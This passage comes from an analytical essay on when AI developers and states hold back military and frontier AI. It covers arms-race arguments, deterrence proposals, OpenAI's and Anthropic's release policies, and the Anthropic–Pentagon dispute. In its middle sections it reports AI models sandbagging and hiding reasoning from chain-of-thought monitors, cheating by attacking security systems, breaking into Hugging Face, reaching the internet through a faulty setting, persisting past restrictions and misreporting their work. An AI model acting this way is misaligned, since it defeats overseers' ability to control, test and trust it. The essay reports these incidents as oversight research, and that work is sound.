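One military argument against holding back is that an army that waits for a person to approve every shot may lose to one that does not. If its enemies know this, it may also be less able to deter them. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, quotes Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Supporters of military AI add that a more accurate weapon needs fewer shots and a smaller warhead, so delaying it could lead to more deaths among civilians as well as soldiers.

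Armies already use AI in combat. Mother Jones reports that in the war between Russia and Ukraine, AI takes control of many drones for the last 500 metres of their approach. The magazine also reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets in real time between 7 October 2023 and the end of 2025, and that the Pentagon has used AI-powered weapons and tools, including Claude, in the American-Israeli war against Iran.

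These brief second-hand reports are better evidence that armies use AI than that it works. The Israeli figure counts detections, some of which may be wrong or never lead to a strike. "Using Claude" could mean anything from summarising reports to ranking targets. A claim that AI helps armies win would need a comparison with similar units that fought without it, and none of the three reports includes one.

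The war in Ukraine provides the best support for the military case against holding back. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, but a drone that can fly the final approach on its own may still hit its target. If the operator has already selected that target, a human is still "in the loop" by the Pentagon's definition. An army could therefore keep this advantage and still refuse to field weapons that choose their own targets.

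The claim about precision has less support. Mother Jones cites a United Nations report from November that attributes more than 80% of Sudan's 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026 to drone strikes. The figure does not separate strikes by semi-autonomous drones from other drone strikes, so it cannot show whether AI increased or reduced civilian casualties. Accuracy also protects civilians only if the weapon's user identifies them correctly and wants to spare them.

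Scharre objects to extending military automation beyond close defence to wider areas of war. He accepts that machines are faster than people, and armed forces already automate some close defence of ships and bases because people cannot react to incoming missiles in time. But if both sides automate more of war to keep up with each other, neither gains a relative advantage, and fighting may spread faster than their leaders can stop it. He compares this to high-frequency trading, which has contributed to sudden market crashes. Financial regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that pause trading automatically, but no regulator can impose a pause on two armies. He also recalls that Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly from fear of French work on poison gas. The weapons increased suffering on both sides without giving either much advantage.

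This is a better argument for an agreement than for one side holding back alone. If an army keeps human approval and its enemy removes it, the army still faces a faster enemy, even if both would have been safer with slower weapons.

Scharre's economic history gives stronger support to selective restraint. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany industrialised early and more than doubled their output per person, while Russia's rose by only 7%. He expects the larger long-term advantages of AI to come from civilian uses, because productivity gains compound. A country can therefore refuse to automate decisions to kill and still use AI in factories, hospitals and supply depots. But growth over decades would come too late to help a country that may lose a war this year.

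### "The systems are not reliable enough"

Another argument for holding back is unreliability, which Anthropic gave as a reason to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, raised the problem much earlier. In a 2017 report quoted by Scharre, the group called deep neural networks immature in reliability and doubted that ordinary software engineering could validate them. Today's language models are also deep neural networks. They are far more capable than the systems of 2017, but testers still have trouble ruling out rare failures.

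Showing that a system is reliable is difficult partly for statistical reasons. If a system passes n independent trials without failing, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, the failure rate could still be about 3% after 100 successful trials, and showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000. The trials must also resemble the conditions of use, and in war they may not, because the enemy is looking for conditions that the testers missed.

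When real targets are rare, even an accurate system can produce a list of targets that is mostly wrong. Suppose a targeting system screens 100,000 people, of whom 500 are fighters. It recognises 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Its list contains 450 fighters and 995 civilians, so more than two-thirds of the people on it are civilians. If engineers cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the civilian share falls to about 18%. An officer with independent information could remove many of the remaining errors, but one who trusts the list would approve them.

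Small errors also accumulate over long operations. If an AI agent completed each step of AISI's 32-step attack 98% of the time and could not recover from a failure, it would finish only about 52% of its attempts. In AISI's actual runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. A real operation would be harder, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. A military buyer therefore could not conclude from success in such a test that an agent was ready for use.

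Militaries can cut corners on testing even when no rival is close. Four V-22 Osprey aircraft crashed during development, killing 30 American service members. Investigators found that schedule pressure had led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

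One reply is that armies never wait for perfect equipment. Accidents caused nearly 32% of deaths among American service members from 2006 to 2020, and Scharre describes armed forces as relatively tolerant of such risks. A commander compares a new system with the alternatives, which include tired and frightened soldiers who also misidentify targets. On this view, a system should go into use once it makes fewer serious mistakes than they do, and holding it back after that point leads to more deaths.

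That is a reasonable standard, but it is harder to meet than it sounds. A thousand drones running the same software can all make the same mistake in the same hour, which a thousand soldiers would rarely do. An average error rate doesn't show this difference. Mistakes can also harm people who, unlike those who join the military, never accepted any risk, such as a family whose house is wrongly identified.

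The argument from reliability supports delaying a system until it has passed suitable tests, and it weakens as the system improves. It offers little support for holding back mass surveillance, because better accuracy would reduce wrongful suspicion but also make it easier for a government to track everyone it wanted to.

### The dispute over the term "arms race"

Scharre argues that military AI is not an arms race, though people who argue for speed often describe it as one. He uses a 1979 definition by Michael Wallace, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more competing countries. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation and arms-race growth at more than 10%, sometimes as high as 25%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. He also points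 out that AI is not itself a weapon.

That figure is six years old, so it is not enough to establish what is happening in 2026. Wallace's test would also miss a good deal of competition in AI. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in one year from that level, its total budget would have grown by only 0.7%. Scharre excludes private investment because most of it does not go into weapons, but a company can sell the same general-purpose model to both an army and a bank.

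Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. The choice of words can affect safety, because officials who believe they are in a race may field systems before testing them properly. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly warned that hype could make a race more dangerous. But a new name does not remove the underlying fear, and Scharre himself compares the competition in speed to the "arms races" that biologists describe between predators and prey.

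### "A dominant lead keeps the peace"

Some advocates of speed want more than a lead of a few months. They hope that democracies will be the first to build artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, and will become too strong for anyone to challenge. They fear that otherwise an authoritarian state will gain this power and use it to dominate them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". It also cites a commission of the US Congress that recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

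Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions behind this plan but argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, including a way to defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents. The second is that states understand this and care most about survival. If so, China or Russia would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and would have reason to attack before it was finished. It might limit itself to hacking or conventional strikes on data centres or chip factories, in the hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

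The United States could escape this danger if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, but that contradicts the second assumption. It could try to hide the project, which is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Its rivals might also hold off on attacking because they expected to win the race, but then the United States would not have a safe lead. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint if they could verify it, as in the coordination game in RAND's model. They do not claim that superintelligence would be decisive. If it would not be, the cases for preventive attack and for racing both weaken.

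Hendrycks and colleagues, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, think the threat of attack could itself keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the training of a model, then openly attack a data centre's computers or power supply. Bombing would be a later step, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would probably be unnecessary. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection.

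Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Their own proposal, an AI version of mutual assured destruction, also depends on good information. Instead of retaliating after an attack, a state must strike first, based on its spies' judgement of how far a rival has got. Covert sabotage may also be a poor signal. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training is unpredictable enough to hide an attack, but a government that blames a failed run on a software bug won't know it has been warned.

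The threat covers projects that might produce overwhelming power, but it does not stop an army from deploying targeting software or a police force from buying face recognition. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to adopt AI-enabled weapons, which they consider increasingly essential to military strength.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reduce the risk of a preventive attack even if it did develop such AI. The paper uses "restraint" to mean a policy of not threatening other countries' survival, whatever AI the United States has. This is a promise about how the United States would use its power, and it does not require delaying deployment.

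A simple calculation shows why even an imperfect promise could help. Suppose a rival thinks that, if it does nothing, the American project will lead to its destruction with probability q. If it attacks, there is a probability w that the conflict grows into an equally ruinous war. If the conflict does not grow, the attack stops the project with probability s. The rival does better by attacking only if

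q > w / [1 − (1 − w)(1 − s)].

With w = 0.1 and s = 0.8, the threshold is about 12%. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that AI can give a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that, if it can, the United States will get that advantage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. Multiplying these gives q = 15%, so the rival attacks. If American reassurance lowers the last figure to 40%, q falls to 10% and the rival waits. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate Patell and Guest's point that reassurance does not have to be complete. The threshold also depends on the fear of a wider war, rising to about 35% with w = 0.3.

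Making such a promise believable is harder. A state can "tie its hands" by promising in public, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. But overwhelming power might be worth far more than a reputation. An aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until it was dominant and then break it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government is sincere when it makes the promise, but its leaders are later replaced or changed by power. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy.

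They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy its rivals in this way. Some of these depend on technology that does not exist yet. They think credible restraint would be difficult if a rival were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power, but more feasible if the rival were unsure whether such power is possible, whether the United States will get it or whether it would last.

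Patell and Guest acknowledge that the short leads of recent years would be a poor guide to the future if better AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead could then grow into a much larger one. A government that expects this has more reason to race, but its rivals also have more reason to attack early.

### When to hold back alone

A company or state gains most from holding back alone when someone will use the delay to reduce the risk. If a model that finds software flaws is four months ahead of its rivals, its developer can give it to maintainers first and have some of the worst flaws repaired. The developer would lose customers by waiting a fifth month and would prevent little misuse, because attackers could use another model by then. Even the first four months of delay would do little good if the maintainers have no staff to handle the reports.

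Restraint can also be in a party's own interest when deployment would harm that party. An army has good reason to delay a weapon that might fire on its own troops or start a war by mistake, even if its enemy is less careful. It can often limit what it gives up by restricting one function, such as the selection of human targets, and keeping others, such as missile defence.

Restraint reassures a frightened rival only if it is visible and hard to reverse. A secret decision not to pursue dominance reassures nobody, and a public one may not reassure the rival for long if the next government can cancel it.

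Holding back unilaterally mostly benefits a rival when that rival already has an equivalent system, the system gives an immediate advantage, and nobody uses the delay to reduce the danger. A ministry that refuses to use AI to search its networks for flaws after attackers have begun to do so leaves those flaws for the attackers to find. An army that removes automatic guidance from its drones during a war may lose battles without making its enemy any more careful.

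A company that refuses surveillance work usually loses the contract to another supplier. Refusal still protects people if the replacement is slower or less capable, or if the dispute alerts a court or legislature to a secret programme it can stop.

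## How developers delay or limit the release of a capability

AI companies that hold back a model follow roughly the same procedure. They list the capabilities that would need extra protection, test each new model for them and decide whether their safeguards are good enough for release. They may then give the full capability to a few vetted users and a restricted version to everyone else, and can widen or withdraw access later. OpenAI tried an early form of staged release in February 2019, when it published only a small version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared people would use the largest one to produce fake news and spam. It released the largest version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

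OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through the whole procedure in 2026. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after the first public warning about it.

### Writing a threshold and testing for it

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. A model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also counts as "Critical" if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than the level below, "High".

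If a company sets a threshold early, its managers do not have to decide what counts as dangerous when a finished product is ready to sell. But the company can still change the threshold later. According to its revision log (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026 to more closely match the threat it was worried about. Two weeks later it released Fable 5. The change may well have been an improvement, since it is hard to word a threshold years ahead, but when a launch is so close, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is correcting a threshold or making the release easier.

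OpenAI (2026) announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Before it finished testing, it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. Acting when it could no longer show that the danger was absent was more cautious than waiting for tests to prove a danger, because a company that waits for proof will release a model whenever the tests are unclear.

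OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file, and it combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary account full control. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model.

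Tests are often inconclusive. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time a study ends.

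A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could sandbag without its monitors noticing. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at keeping incriminating material out of it. OpenAI found this mainly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, so it is weak evidence that Astra would do so unprompted. But it does make a low score on a future test less reassuring.

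### Deciding whether to release

The company that builds a model also decides whether it is safe enough to sell. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Outside evaluators have recently begun to work inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's staffing for this work is in dispute. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

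OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the model's Critical rating. The rating required the company to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and OpenAI said in the same post that it had them. OpenAI's threshold therefore requires more protection, but a company that believes it has that protection can release a model without much delay.

OpenAI's evidence covered misuse by customers and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

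These are large improvements, but OpenAI trained the model, designed the tests and graded them. It also based the cheating test on an incident it already knew about, so the model may still misbehave in situations nobody has thought of.

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful in an assistant that has to work for hours, but it may also lead the model to keep trying after it meets a restriction. OpenAI also found that the model was not good enough at telling users what kind of work it had done.

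The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behaviour in internal tests, which had little to do with the cyber threshold. OpenAI deserves credit for withholding the model on those grounds, because a rule about capabilities alone would have missed the problem. But while a capability threshold is published, nobody outside the company can tell how high "the bar" was, or whether OpenAI would have set it as high if it had needed the sale more. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and the decision left it without an update for about seven weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

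### Vetted users and everyone else

OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The general public got the same model with several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added classifiers (separate programs that look for abuse) and reviewed suspicious activity afterwards. It also made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered high-risk.

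The layers are necessary because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again. Repeated attempts also give the classifiers more chances to detect the user, and they give the company more reason to close the account.

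Stricter safeguards also block more legitimate work. OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes slow or stop harmless tasks, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a flagged task that a company runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops. The monitoring is also expensive, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing at about 20%. A competitor that skips the monitoring can offer a cheaper model with fewer interruptions.

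Anthropic made a similar split but gave the two versions different names. Fable 5, which it released on 9 June, is Mythos with safeguards that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to The Next Web. The separate names help customers and regulators tell which version someone has, but a Fable user who gets past the safeguards still has something close to Mythos. The June export directive covered both models.

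Vetting does little to limit military use. A defence ministry is easy to identify and has networks to protect, so it is likely to be among the first to get access, especially in the United States, where the June executive order provides for early government access. Astra's safeguards address malicious users and a model that acts without permission, but not a government that has permission to use the model and does so in a way the developer would object to.

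### Widening and withdrawing access

In a staged release, the developer ideally widens access because evidence from the first users is reassuring, but access also widens through new products. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots" to the model's system card, the document that records its safety tests (OpenAI 2026, change log). Dots are agents powered by Astra that run all the time. An always-on agent has many more opportunities to make a mistake than a chatbot that answers one question, even though the underlying model is the same. A developer that reviews only new models could miss this kind of widening.

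A developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs on computers it controls, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos in June, but withdrawal becomes harder as customers build products on the model. Anthropic was also obeying a government order. A company that withdrew a popular model on its own judgement would have to explain to those customers why it had released the model, and would probably face pressure to add another safeguard instead.

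### Use inside the company

When a company decides not to release a model, its own staff can still use it. They may test it, write software with it or use it to help train its successor, and an accident in any of this work can have effects outside the company.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were not working for a customer, so tighter rules on public access would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it, which would mean that its own researchers were using a model with weaker safeguards than the public had.

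Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents it reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). It also stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The company had to interrupt some safety testing because the testing itself had become dangerous.

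OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back some larger runs until 28 August. For Astra, it added a behavioural test that staff had to complete before using the model more widely inside the company. But on 20 September another model used a faulty network setting to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A review before internal use would not have caught this model, because it was still in training.

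OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it goes to customers. During research, it keeps models off the live internet and has its strongest models try to escape. Once a model is in employee use, employees can give it access to the internet and the company's messages and code, so the company relies more on the model to behave well. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but a person or another program must first notice the problem.

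The gap between the models companies use internally and those they release may grow. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some of the companies' next models might never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying a report by Axios. The models were better than anything on sale at mathematics, science and AI research, but harder to control in tests. Keeping such a model private protects the public from misuse by customers, but the company can still use it for research while outsiders cannot study its faults. Rivals who suspect this may speed up their own development, even though the company has released nothing.

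### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes it as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy set up "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards. If a model crossed a capability threshold, the company had to have the next level's safeguards in place. But versions 2.0 to 2.2 noted that Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

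Anthropic had already loosened some details of its policy. In 2024 it admitted that it had completed a round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third safety level, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders. Both changes were modest and Anthropic disclosed them, but they show how a company can keep to its policy by adjusting it.

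Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made much larger changes. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the stronger measures are now only recommendations. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a Risk Report every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances, which did not yet apply to the models Anthropic had in February.

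*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, sets out what Anthropic still promises at each threshold. If a model could carry out high-stakes sabotage, the company will describe the model's capabilities and how it monitors them. If a model could automate AI research, the company will pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. Because these promises only require the company to explain and to try, it can keep them without delaying a release.

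*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a discussion of a fictional scenario on the forum LessWrong, quotes the new policy's appendix on competitors as requiring Anthropic to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" when it is ahead. The delay ends once the company has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or once it has used up its lead. This is close to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the leader takes as much care as its lead allows. If leads stay as short as they have recently been, the promise might require a delay of only weeks.

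Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. Its tests had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments that a danger had arrived. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And a single company could not meet the highest requirements alone. On this last point, Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to satisfy, but it thought this would defeat the levels' purpose.

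The last reason is the most persuasive. If no company can meet a requirement, a company that has promised to stop until it meets that requirement must either stop while its competitors continue, which few people would expect, or use an exception like the one in the old policy. Admitting this in advance is more honest. But Anthropic made the change before it reached the higher levels, so nobody learned whether it would have kept its pledge once that became expensive.

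The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that version 3 drops the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. He adds that a separate document, which the company wrote to comply with new laws, has no binding rules on internal use. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays this criticism and a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as its delay of Mythos and its dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly but thinks circumstances forced some of them.

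Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, as any company is. With a pledge, others know when the company will stop, so they can plan around it and notice if the company breaks it. The clarification doesn't help a rival that would hold back only if Anthropic did, because the rival still doesn't know when Anthropic would pause.

Later revisions strengthened some of the oversight. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, kept the appendix on competitors.

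### Pauses without a pledge

Since it dropped the pledge, Anthropic has paused more than once. On 30 November it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, and moved technical staff to safety and security projects. It will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. This is one of the few limits that apply directly to internal use, though two weeks is a short time to find a fault that rarely appears.

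OpenAI, by contrast, still promises to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Lehane (2026) made this promise for the company in September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and wrote that its framework required it. OpenAI decides for itself when safeguards are sufficient, so in practice its promise may not differ much from Anthropic's freedom to pause.

Both companies' conduct in 2026 suggests that a written pledge does not reliably predict whether a company will pause. Dangerous incidents seem to have mattered more, at least over the summer. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and the two closest competitors were often slowing down at about the same time, which reduced the competitive disadvantage of pausing. We therefore can't tell from these pauses what either company would do if it had to wait a year while the other went ahead. In *We Must Pace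 the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and argues for slowing it enough to proceed safely.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI now wants shared limits on capabilities, so that a company does not lose ground by taking more precautions.

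## Contract limits on military and surveillance use

Pausing a release gives a developer no control over how customers use the model once they have it. A developer that sells to an army but objects to some of what armies do has to write usage restrictions, persuade the army to accept them and find a way to enforce them. In 2026 a dispute over two such restrictions led the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic, and two American courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully.

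### Policy, contract and safeguard

A usage restriction often begins in a policy that the developer writes for its customers in general and can change at any time. A contract clause binds one named customer to the rule, and neither side can change it alone. Large customers negotiate their contracts, which may also exempt them from parts of the policy. Developers can also build technical safeguards by training the model to refuse a task or by running a separate program that blocks or records suspicious requests.

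Suppose a ministry buys the flaw-finding model and the developer forbids attacks on foreign networks. The policy states what the developer objects to, and the clause lets the developer cancel the contract if it learns of an attack. Only the safeguard can interrupt an attack in progress, but it will also interrupt some of the ministry's defensive work, which looks much like an attack.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes how these layers worked for Claude. For the commercial version, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, runs software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a different version, Claude Gov. Its monitoring software gave prompts a risk score but could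 not block anything, and Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the prompts. The usage policy was therefore only a contractual limit. If an analyst had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it, and better software probably would not have recognised the surveillance.

Government customers have practical reasons to want weaker safeguards. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The government's lawyers still cited the episode repeatedly as a reason to distrust the company.

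### How companies loosened their bans

Developers used to rule out military work more broadly. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words and kept a narrower ban on developing weapons. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors. In February 2025 Google deleted the promise in its 2018 AI principles not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

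Anthropic also loosened its limits by granting exemptions. By January 2026, its policy for companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to Lin's order. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

These narrower rules are harder to enforce than the bans they replaced. A company knows whether it has sold a model to an army, but it often cannot see inside the army's systems to check whether the army is using the model for permitted intelligence work or prohibited surveillance.

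### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

Anthropic was an established supplier before the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 Anthropic won its two-year contract of up to $200 million. The two limits applied throughout this period, and Lin found no record that the Pentagon had identified Anthropic as a possible supply chain risk before 2 March 2026.

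In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Anthropic's model Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow the department and its contractors to use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

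Anthropic defended its two limits in different ways. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, which could change as models improve. Its objection to domestic surveillance was partly about reliability too, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But Anthropic also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. An agency that lawfully bought a billion location records could once have done little with most of them. With a capable model, it might turn them into a record of each person's movements without breaking any law, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent this.

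Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to March. They disagree about a meeting on 4 December. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, if only the company can grant exceptions, that creates the problem Michael described, because a commander may need one immediately.

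Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

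President Trump responded on social media on the afternoon of 27 February, ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. As written, this would have covered, for example, a caterer at an army base that used Claude to plan its menus. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

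Michael wrote a four-page memorandum afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth relied on it the next day to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The company received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from their systems. It continued to use Anthropic's models to support operations in the war against Iran, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

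### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. The table compares the outcomes. (U.S.C. stands for the United States Code, the collected federal statutes.)

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, by one judge | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
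| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
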